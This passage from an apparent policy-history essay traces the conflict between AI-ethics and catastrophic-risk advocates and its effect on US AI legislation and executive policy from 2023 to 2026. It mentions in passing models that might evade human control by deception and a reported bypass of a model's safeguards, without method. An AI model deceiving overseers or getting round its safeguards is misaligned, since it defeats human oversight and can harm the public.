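The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, as their content would suggest, without making them think it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, which fits Häggström's suggestion that worry about one AI risk can spread to others, but this rise was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3.

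One result gave some support to the idea of distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check their earlier findings, and this one did not hold up. The new estimate was +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement in each category instead of one chosen at random. But all its participants were American, whereas half of those in Study 2 were British, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

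Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact. After a year of headlines about extinction, Americans were still more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had worried about distraction, responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions that influence policy, but thought the fear had not come true in the coalitions either. In his view, the camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

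The experiments cannot settle that second question. A participant can give both extinction and discrimination an 8, because rating one highly does not require rating the other lower. Campaigners worry most about competition for limited resources, such as a Senate committee's hearing days and a foundation's grant money. Seeing five headlines in one sitting is also much weaker exposure than a legislator's office gets from months of briefings, visits from famous scientists and staff who specialise in one kind of risk.

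### Competition for money, seats and time

The rights camp's resentment went beyond funding. According to Bristow and colleagues, its members also thought the catastrophic-risk camp was better at getting sympathisers into influential positions and at shaping how governments saw the problem. Some had suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that later spent heavily on safety. People in the catastrophic-risk camp also complained about critics who called their fears a fetish or traced their ideas to eugenics.

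It is harder to show that one camp gained funding at the other's expense. The two had largely different donors, and some rights donors gave more after extinction became front-page news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. There is no sign that funders deserted the rights groups, though the groups might have raised still more without the extinction debate.

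The catastrophic-risk camp had an advantage in access to officials in Washington. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) summarised Politico's reporting that Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, and so did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

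Critics feared that the fellows would divert Congress from rules on immediate harms. Fellows in the right offices could plausibly do this, much more so than headlines could by influencing the public. But Lazzaro reports the fear and the placements, and does not identify a rule that a fellow talked a senator out of. Determining whether the division held up bills in Congress requires evidence about the bills.

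A summit has a fixed number of seats, and in Britain the rights camp thought it had lost out. Two days before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, more than 100 organisations, including unions and human-rights groups, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they protested that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". In the text quoted by UNI Global Union, one of the signatories, they objected to a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks.

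The letter repeats the distraction claim, this time about something that really was scarce. Yet the signatories aimed most of their anger at the government, which chose the guests, and at "a select few corporations" that they accused of trying to write the rules. They treated existential risk as the companies' topic. A catastrophic-risk campaigner who wanted those companies regulated might have read the letter as an attack, or as a complaint worth signing.

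The clearest case of one subject crowding out another in legislators' time comes from the last weeks of negotiation over the EU AI Act. Rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, were not in the Commission's original proposal, but by late 2023 they dominated the talks. Project DISCO's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, which argued the technology industry's case, complained that negotiators had recently discussed almost nothing else and that the rules for high-risk systems were still badly defined. In December, negotiators met for 22 hours before breaking off, exhausted. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that by then they had provisional terms on foundation models, and that the rules on police use of AI were holding up the deal.

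The regulation of foundation models, the subject closest to the catastrophic-risk agenda, took up time that negotiators might have spent on rights, but the rights groups wanted it discussed too. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* listed it among the "vital issues" still open, next to limits on AI in policing and migration. Don't Spy EU, a campaign against biometric surveillance, declared that letting the makers of foundation models regulate themselves would violate every citizen's digital rights. The rights groups feared unaccountable companies and people on the catastrophic-risk side feared uncontrollable models, but both wanted binding rules, so the two camps were not opponents on this issue.

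Outside audits, which Arnold and Toner listed among the measures both camps could support, also addressed the concerns of both. An essay in TIME pointed out that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control. The two camps worked together on such proposals less than this shared appeal would suggest. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the fields, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight with real powers, including audits, compared with only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side.

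The rivalry was therefore real, but it involved only some people on some occasions. Well-known figures attacked each other in public, especially in 2023, and their camps wanted the same invitations and the same hours of legislators' time. But most researchers on either side ignored the other, the public did not have to choose between them, and campaigners from both camps wanted the largest law of the period to treat the most capable models in much the same way.

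This evidence shows that the conflict came before the retreat, as the argument requires. But it also makes the rest of the argument harder to prove, because the simplest explanation for one camp's failure to defend the other's safeguards in 2025 is that it had never worked on them.

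## Whether the division kept Congress from legislating in 2023 and 2024

Together, the two camps might have won a federal statute, which Trump could not have revoked on his own, so their rivalry may have harmed both agendas before 2025. This is true only if some bill came close enough to passing that their joint support could have changed the outcome.

Any bill was hard to pass in the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Republicans narrowly controlled the House, and Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate, where opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. An AI law therefore needed the support of at least nine Republican senators, and Republican leaders had to schedule the vote in the House. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, opposed licensing AI developers and creating new agencies. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House's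 AI task force, told Fox News that he still hoped to pass a short list of "easy, basic bills".

### The Insight Forums

In May 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, said there was "no time for waste or delay" on AI. He started with meetings rather than a bill. That autumn he, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed sessions with outside experts, called AI Insight Forums.

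Both camps took part in Schumer's Senate forums on AI. According to VentureBeat, the 21 guests at the second forum included Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who campaigns against AI regulation. The *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) gives the title of the eighth as "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute on the rights side. The speakers listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, also include Bengio, a partner at Andreessen's firm, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. The eighth was the only one of the nine forums mainly about catastrophe. Others covered work, elections, privacy and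 high-stakes uses of AI, so Schumer did not drop the rights agenda to make room for catastrophic risk.

The senators spent far more time hearing from companies than hearing about catastrophic risk. Rights groups published a count the following May showing that 41% of the participants were affiliated with the technology industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) finds that participants also overwhelmingly represented the industry at the public hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

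After the last forums, in December 2023, Rounds would not name any of the "five or six" bills he said the four senators were looking at, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The forums had therefore produced no bill for the two camps to help pass or defeat. Hearing such different fears may have discouraged the senators from drafting one, but none of them is known to have given that as a reason.

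### The roadmap and the shadow report

On 15 May 2024 the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap instead of a bill. They wrote that they meant to complement the work of the Senate's committees, and they left the committees to decide what to legislate. They named "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that had led them to form the group. Their firmest goal was to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI.

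Roll Call (2024) reported that technology companies welcomed the roadmap but most civil-society groups did not. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, thought it lacked details about preventing harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said it proposed no adequate protection for civil rights and urged Congress to start from the committee's own model bill. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted 28 uses of the word "innovation" and three of "bias", two of them in the appendix.

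Five days later, thirteen groups, including AI Now and Color of Change, released a rival document, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a shadow report. Dozens of other organisations and scholars signed it, including Bender. The groups demanded laws in eleven areas, among them racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change, but not catastrophic risk.

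The omission looks like indifference rather than hostility. In their summary, the groups blamed Schumer, who controlled the Senate's timetable and had brought no AI bill to a vote, and the companies whose "self-serving voices" he had invited. They did not blame researchers who feared extinction. One of their demands was for proper testing of AI systems before anyone relies on companies' claims, which would have suited the catastrophic-risk camp too. A joint demand from the two camps might have embarrassed Schumer more.

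It might still have failed to move the Republicans whose votes he needed. Young, who co-wrote the roadmap, had told Politico he was "apprehensive about constraining innovation", according to Transformer. He also thought people became more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken as they learned more about the models. If even the Republicans who had spent a year on the subject saw little need for binding rules, the camps would have had to persuade them as well as settle their own dispute.

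### The privacy bill

The rights agenda's best chance of a broad new statute was the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill that was not mainly about AI. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, her Republican counterpart in the House, published a draft in April 2024. It would have limited the personal data companies could collect. Its civil-rights provisions would have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate and required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm.

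A new House draft in June left those provisions out to try to win over Republicans. Civil-rights groups that had wanted the bill turned against it. The change did not satisfy House Republican leaders either, and on 27 June Rodgers cancelled the committee's vote shortly before it was due to begin. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and privacy in July but left the bill off its voting agenda at the end of the month, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) noted.

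House Republicans removed the civil-rights provisions and then stopped the bill. The catastrophic-risk camp had no prominent part in either decision. It did not visibly defend the provisions, but privacy law was not among its usual subjects, and there is no evidence that the feud kept it away or that Republican leaders would have listened to it. The rights groups lost these provisions to opponents of regulation, and would probably have lost them even if nobody had publicly warned about extinction.

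### The bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent

The catastrophic-risk agenda came closer to legislation. In April 2024 Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the US AI Safety Institute into law, so that no later president could abolish it without Congress. The bill had Republican co-sponsors and would have required little of companies, since the institute would test models and write voluntary guidelines. As introduced, the bill also served the rights agenda, because some of these guidelines were to cover how to keep AI systems from violating privacy and other rights.

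The Commerce Committee took the bill off its agenda in May and returned to it on 31 July, at a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. There were 33 bills to get through. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, ridiculed both agendas in his opening statement and complained that the bill wrote a "radical AI Safety Institute" into law, MeriTalk reported. He proposed a series of amendments, including these:

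| What Cruz proposed | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the section establishing the institute | Failed |
| Stop the president from regulating AI unless Congress had explicitly authorised it | Failed |
| Replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the White House's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights" and anything similar | Failed; no other senator supported it |
| Forbid federal agencies to promote certain ideas about race, sex and bias in AI | Passed |
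| Make outside fellows at agencies certify that they do no inherently governmental work, and audit their use every year | Passed |

The fellows amendment raised a sensitive issue for the catastrophic-risk camp, because the audits would have had to identify who was paying each fellow. But it covered only fellows doing work for agencies under the bill, not those in congressional offices.

The amendment on race, sex and bias was much more damaging. It became section 304 of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* in the version the committee sent to the Senate. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to forbid any agency rule, policy or guidance that required, recommended or encouraged any of thirteen ideas. The first nine, such as the idea that one race is superior to another, come almost word for word from an order that Trump signed in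 2020 and Biden revoked.

The other four were about AI. Agencies could no longer have encouraged developers to design systems that avoid disparate impacts, which are effects that disadvantage one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended them. Agencies also could not have encouraged developers to adjust their data to avoid such effects, or to assess a system for them before using it. The last idea ruled out was that agencies should check developers' data against official views of bias and misinformation.

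In the earlier example of hiring software that scores women lower, the older civil-rights statutes would still have applied to the employer. But a Labor Department official could not even have recommended that the vendor check for the problem before selling the product. The section would have conflicted with much of the civil-rights guidance that came out of Biden's order.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote (*Executive Session*, 2024), so there is no tally of who accepted it in that form. The bill would have given the catastrophic-risk agenda a permanent institute while stopping agencies from doing much of the rights agenda's work, so it gave the catastrophic-risk camp an opportunity to sacrifice the rights agenda if it was willing to.

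The catastrophic-risk camp's public reaction does not suggest that it welcomed the amendment. Transformer warned its readers, many of them in that camp, that the amendment targeted "lots of AI ethics provisions". In November the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compared the Senate bill with a House version by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, which had no such clause. The table called the Senate clause "problematic" because it could keep agencies from doing valuable research. This objection concerned agencies' freedom to do research rather than discrimination, but it put a leading catastrophic-risk group on the rights camp's side. It is unknown how hard the institute pressed senators to remove the clause.

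Less is known about what rights groups did for the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* described the bill's more than 45 supporters as technology organisations, companies and "AI safety policy advocates", and did not mention civil-rights groups. Those groups may have opposed the bill, ignored it, or never been asked to sign. After the markup, they had a good reason not to support it that was unrelated to the rivalry.

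The bill then ran out of time. In August the law firm Mintz thought it was unlikely to pass before the end of an election year (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, 2024). The sponsors' only remaining hope was that leaders would attach it to a must-pass bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress. NOTUS reported in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that members of both parties were optimistic, and Rounds had just added his name to the bill. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, campaigned for a package on "safety, innovation, and American leadership".

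Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had been negotiating such a package. Axios (2024) reported that the talks had failed by the first weekend of December, when lawmakers published the annual defence bill. Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away after winning the election. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who was about to become the committee's chair and saw the AI bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Young protested that nobody had ever offered him "a substantive objection" and said he would gladly change the institute's name.

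On 18 December Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate, which never voted on it. Senators had to start again in the next Congress. FastDemocracy's *S 3952* (2026) lists a bill with the same long title that went to the Commerce Committee in February 2026.

### What a united front could have changed

Cruz held out against Republican colleagues and against companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which had asked Congress to pass the bill. Rights groups were unlikely to persuade him where those colleagues and companies had failed, especially as he had just added a ban on much of the groups' work to the bill. Business opposition does not explain why this bill failed, though it may help explain why no stricter bill got as far.

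Bills with more to offer both camps did no better. On the same day in July, the committee approved one on standards for independent evaluators of AI systems, close to the outside audits that Arnold and Toner had recommended as common ground. Another would have made companies that used AI for the most critical purposes assess its risks in detail. Both had Republican sponsors and passed by voice vote, but neither became law. According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the only AI provisions this Congress was likely to pass were those in the defence bill, which mostly told defence agencies to try out more AI. The two failed bills give no sign that appealing to both camps was enough to get a bill through, though the comparison is imperfect because a bill both camps could support is not necessarily one they campaigned for together.

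Once the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, Republicans who disliked the institute had reason to wait, because they could expect a better deal after the election. The rivalry is a more plausible cause of delay in 2023, when Schumer was still deciding what to do. If the two camps had brought him one agreed text that year, he might have moved it before the campaign began. Showing that the rivalry prevented this would require a draft that a senator dropped or a staff member's account of contradictory advice from the two sides, and neither has come to light.

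The institute bill, which came closest to passing, would also have protected little. Neither version gave the institute enforcement power, and the Senate version set aside no money for it. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS. Neither version would have preserved the developers' reporting duties or the civil-rights instructions in Biden's order.

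## The United States in 2025: what a change of government withdrew and what it kept

When the bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent failed in December 2024, almost everything either camp had won from the federal government since 2022 still depended on the president. Donald Trump took office a month later, and his administration withdrew safeguards that belonged to both agendas. It then continued or revived parts of the catastrophic-risk agenda as national-security work, but did not revive the rights agenda in any comparable way. The election explains the withdrawals better than it explains this difference in treatment.

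### The order Trump revoked on his first day

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He opened that document by complaining that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) had corrupted American institutions. It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the AI order was the 59th on the list.

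Trump removed measures from both agendas with a single line, because Biden had put them in the same executive order. The rights agenda lost Biden's instructions to the attorney general and to the labour and housing departments, and the catastrophic-risk agenda lost the compulsory reports from developers of the most capable models.

Separate orders might have fared differently, since Trump's cancellations that day did not cover everything Biden had signed on AI. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI infrastructure stayed in force until 23 July, according to CounselStack. That order was meant to get data centres built, which AI companies wanted. They had much less reason to want a reporting duty, so the order's survival is only slight evidence that a separate order on weapons risks would have lasted.

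Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every action that agencies had taken under the old order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance", and to grant every available exemption until they could do so. Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise its guidance on agencies' own use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

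He named three purposes for American dominance in AI: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Civil rights had no obvious place among them, but people worried about AI-assisted weapons could still appeal to national security.

### The rules for the government's own AI

Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, replaced Shalanda Young's memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. Despite the administration's language in January, he kept most of the rights agenda's safeguards for any AI that he classed as "high-impact", including the tests, impact assessments, independent reviews and monitoring that Young had required. Agencies must also train the staff who operate a system and give the people it affects a chance to appeal to a human where appropriate. They still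 have to stop using a system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver, and they must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memoranda closely in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (OMB is the White House budget office) and were struck more by the continuity than by the changes. Friedler has some stake in that finding, because she helped write the Biden White House's "AI Bill of Rights" and contributed to Young's memorandum, but the two texts support it.

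The cuts they found fell almost entirely on the rights agenda. Vought dropped the duties to notify people harmed by a system and to let people opt out of it. He removed the words "equity" and "bias" altogether. Young had told agencies to reduce harmful disparities even where these were legal, whereas Vought asked only for "appropriate mitigations" and referred to discrimination that was already illegal. He also removed voting infrastructure and many systems used in education from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. He gave agencies another year to comply, although Young's deadline had passed four months earlier.

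Suppose a federal agency had bought the hiring software that scores women lower. Under Vought's rules, it would still have to test the software and consider appeals. But it would no longer have to tell the women that a program had counted against them, and they are unlikely to appeal if they don't know. The agency might also argue that it had no unlawful discrimination to correct, since nobody had meant to discriminate. Later that April, Trump declared in another order that the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects alone, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst deny that this is current law, and note that the doctrine matters more for algorithms than the law on intentional discrimination does.

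The safeguards survived partly because Congress had required them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the budget office to issue guidance on AI and to address bias in AI. A 2022 statute directs the office to draw on principles from Trump's own executive order of December 2020. Friedler and Selbst point out that Vought could not leave out civil rights entirely while those laws stood. They also think that agencies need such detailed instructions to function, and that some of the continuity came from officials who had worked on AI policy before. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings, and Vought kept the post.

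On his first day, Trump removed the civil-rights instructions that rested only on Biden's order, while those with a basis in legislation survived in a weaker form. This is the clearest sign in the federal record that a statute could protect a safeguard from a hostile president. The catastrophic-risk camp had no visible part in saving the surviving instructions, and it had little of its own at stake in the guidance.

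### The institute loses the word "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute had no basis in statute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and in February 2025 the press reported that the new administration was about to make deep staff cuts at both the institute and NIST. Fortune (2025) could not confirm this with NIST or the department. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, warned that the government would lose its "eyes and ears" for detecting when AI might trigger nuclear and biological dangers. He was already framing his case in terms that the new administration might accept, saying that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security.

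In March, NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The old agreement listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. The new one omitted all three and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. It also left out work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling synthetic content, which researchers use against deepfakes and misinformation.

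Both agendas lost here too, but they mainly lost recognition, because the agreement governed research partnerships and bound no AI company. The choice of words shows that officials saw little reason to distinguish the camps. "AI safety" was the usual name for one agenda and "AI fairness" was a term from the other, and the new administration disliked both despite two years of public argument between their supporters.

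On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Six months earlier, Senator Young had offered to change the institute's name if that would save his bill, which would have given the institute a legal footing. Lutnick changed the name without providing that footing.

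The center stayed inside NIST as the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). This is an example of security framing, which presents catastrophic risks as national security threats and leaves out bias and other social harms.

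Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie took the announcement as proof that the institute's core mission would continue with support from both parties. Carvão (2025), who had co-written the analysis of public comments to the White House, saw a shift in focus from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

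MacKenzie was right about the testing. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government early access to their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories agreed to do so in 2026. Carvão was also right about the broader purpose, since Biden's order had covered models that might evade human control by deception and Lutnick did not mention that danger. Concern about it is what most distinguishes the catastrophic-risk camp from ordinary security officials.

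### What the Action Plan cut and what it kept

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, treated the two agendas differently. The table compares the plan's recommendations on subjects that matter to each, using the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | What the plan recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and diversity | Delete references to DEI from NIST's framework for managing AI risk; buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias" | Loss to the rights agenda |
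| Misinformation | Delete references to it from the same framework | Loss to the rights agenda |
| Consumer protection | Review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier AI investigations and orders, and seek to change or cancel those that burden innovation unduly | Loss to the rights agenda |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded laboratories use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and check customers, and enforce this | Gain for the catastrophic-risk agenda |
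| Model evaluation | Test the most capable models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with developers, and recruit leading researchers to do it | Continuation of the institute's work |
| Interpretability and control | Start a research programme led by the Pentagon's research agency on how models work and how to control them | Gain for the catastrophic-risk agenda |

NIST's framework is voluntary, so deleting words from it removes no legal protection. The review of the Federal Trade Commission was more serious because the commission can bind individual companies. If it has ordered a firm to stop using an unfair algorithm, cancelling the order removes a protection people already have.

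The biosecurity proposal addresses the catastrophic-risk camp's standard example, a model that guides an untrained person through making a pathogen. That person would still need genetic material, and a supplier that checks its customers might refuse to sell it. The White House wanted enforcement rather than promises from the laboratories, which is unusually strict for a plan that begins by criticizing excessive regulation.

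On interpretability, America's AI Action Plan read much like the work of catastrophic-risk researchers. It said that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to trust where lives are at stake. But the plan sought better understanding so that the armed forces could use AI more, whereas many people in the catastrophic-risk camp wanted developers to hold back until they had that understanding.

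The plan did not restore what the catastrophic-risk agenda had lost in January. None of its recommendations would require AI developers to report their test results or delay a release, and the White House listed the rescission of Biden's order among its achievements. The agenda retained testing and gained research, but both depended on companies' consent and the administration's continued interest.

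The administration was also prepared to act on some harms that AI was already causing. America's AI Action Plan praised the Take It Down Act, a new law against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and asked the Justice Department to help courts deal with fabricated evidence. It also proposed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But the administration rejected the subjects it associated with DEI and the policing of speech, which were among the rights agenda's main concerns.

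Just Security observed that some safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support. Approving of a testing programme does not mean approving of the cuts on bias, and the advocates may simply have been pleased to get more than they had expected. Their support does look like the outcome that the rivalry argument predicts, in which one camp accepts terms that leave the other exposed. But there is no good evidence for either of the two things that would have to be true for their silence on bias to count as a cost of the rivalry: that it came from hostility to the rights camp, and that their opposition would have moved an administration that had made hostility to DEI a principle.

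Trump signed the order on "woke AI" the same day. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing (Michigan Public, 2025). *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Historians and fairness researchers could agree that this was a fault. But the order also defines DEI to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", ideas that many researchers use to explain how a hiring model can disadvantage women or minorities without anyone intending it.

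The order's legal reach was narrow. It covered models that the government buys, and Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A company could satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's standing instructions or similar documents, and the budget office could exempt national-security systems. A vendor that broke the terms and failed to fix the breach would have to pay for removing its model. Critics at Brookings thought the procurement policy itself sounded like top-down censorship.

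Much of the damage to the rights agenda was probably indirect. A developer that wants federal contracts now has a reason to be cautious about correcting its models for social bias, even when doing so would make them more accurate. Senator Ted Cruz had already persuaded a Senate committee to adopt a similar clause in July 2024, under Biden, and both Cruz and Trump drew on a campaign against DEI that had begun well outside AI policy. The rivalry between the rights and catastrophic-risk camps had no obvious part in this.

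### Government review returns in 2026

In December 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which mainly targeted state AI laws. In it he boasted of having revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry", but within six months he was setting up a federal review of the most capable models.

The first signs came from NIST, which on 29 May 2026 renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. Its aims became to promote innovation, AI adoption and American technology. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently stopped work. Another of the six groups has "bias" in its title and studies misinformation, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. In July, NIST's *AI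 Consortium FAQs* told members that activities should "resume in earnest" in August. The document also gave them set wording for describing the consortium in public and told them to make no further statements about it.

Trump went further on 2 June by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A draft that Trump rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pressed for 14, according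 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme closely mirrored the one Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land (2026), but the resemblance is only partial. Biden had required developers to submit reports but had not asked for their models. Trump wanted access to the models, which tells officials more, but he made it voluntary and limited the first tests to cyberattacks. He also said he did not intend to create a licensing system. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

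Ten days later the administration acted much more forcefully, using export controls (laws on what may be sold or shown to foreigners) against Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil-liberties institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models and could not restore them until 1 July. According to PYMNTS, the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

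The catastrophic-risk camp had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, and this was the first time Washington had used such power so openly. Few in the camp would have designed it this way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials had acted after the release, without any formal test or agreed threshold, and apparently because of a report that somebody had got round the model's safeguards. Since the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, nobody outside could tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing the company.

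Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had been too dismissive of the risks to prepare for them or hire the experts they needed. If he is right, the retreat of 2025 did harm the catastrophic-risk agenda, even though officials returned to the subject a year later. The reports that Biden had required would have shown officials early on what companies were training. Without those reports, and with less expertise in government, officials had to improvise.

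By early August the administration had reportedly settled the details of its voluntary framework and decided not to publish them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". With the details secret, outside researchers from either camp have little chance to check whether the framework works. It also does nothing for the rights agenda, since officials can find a model too dangerous to release because of its skill in cyberattacks but have no similar procedure for a model that discriminates.

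### How much the election explains

The best evidence for the change-of-government explanation is that Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. They accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing radical left-wing ideas on AI, and wanted development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing" instead. Trump repealed it on the day he took office. The phrase "human flourishing" then reappeared in his order of 23 January, in the new terms for NIST's partners and in Vought's memorandum, so the party's commitment can be traced from the campaign to the documents of individual agencies.

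No other institution could block the repeal, either. Even if the two camps had been close allies since 2022, the only person they could have tried to persuade in January 2025 was a president who had campaigned on the repeal.

The platform offers some support for Leicht's view that the catastrophic-risk agenda suffered from its association with Democratic technology policy. Its complaint about left-wing ideas fits Biden's civil-rights instructions much better than it fits reports on biological weapons. Perhaps Republicans repealed the reporting duty because it was in the same order as those instructions, in which case a closer alliance between the two agendas would not have helped. But Republicans also complained about burdens on innovation, and the reporting duty was the part of the order that burdened AI companies most directly. Republicans therefore had a reason to repeal each half of the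 order even if it had not contained the other.

Trump's officials renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created, but kept its tests, so a wish to erase Biden's work does not fully explain the changes. Republican beliefs explain them better. The party disliked DEI and cared about defence, so the new government cut the work on bias and kept the work on weapons. Industry lobbying may also have influenced the Action Plan, but companies' interests alone would not explain why a president objected to how an AI model depicted Vikings.

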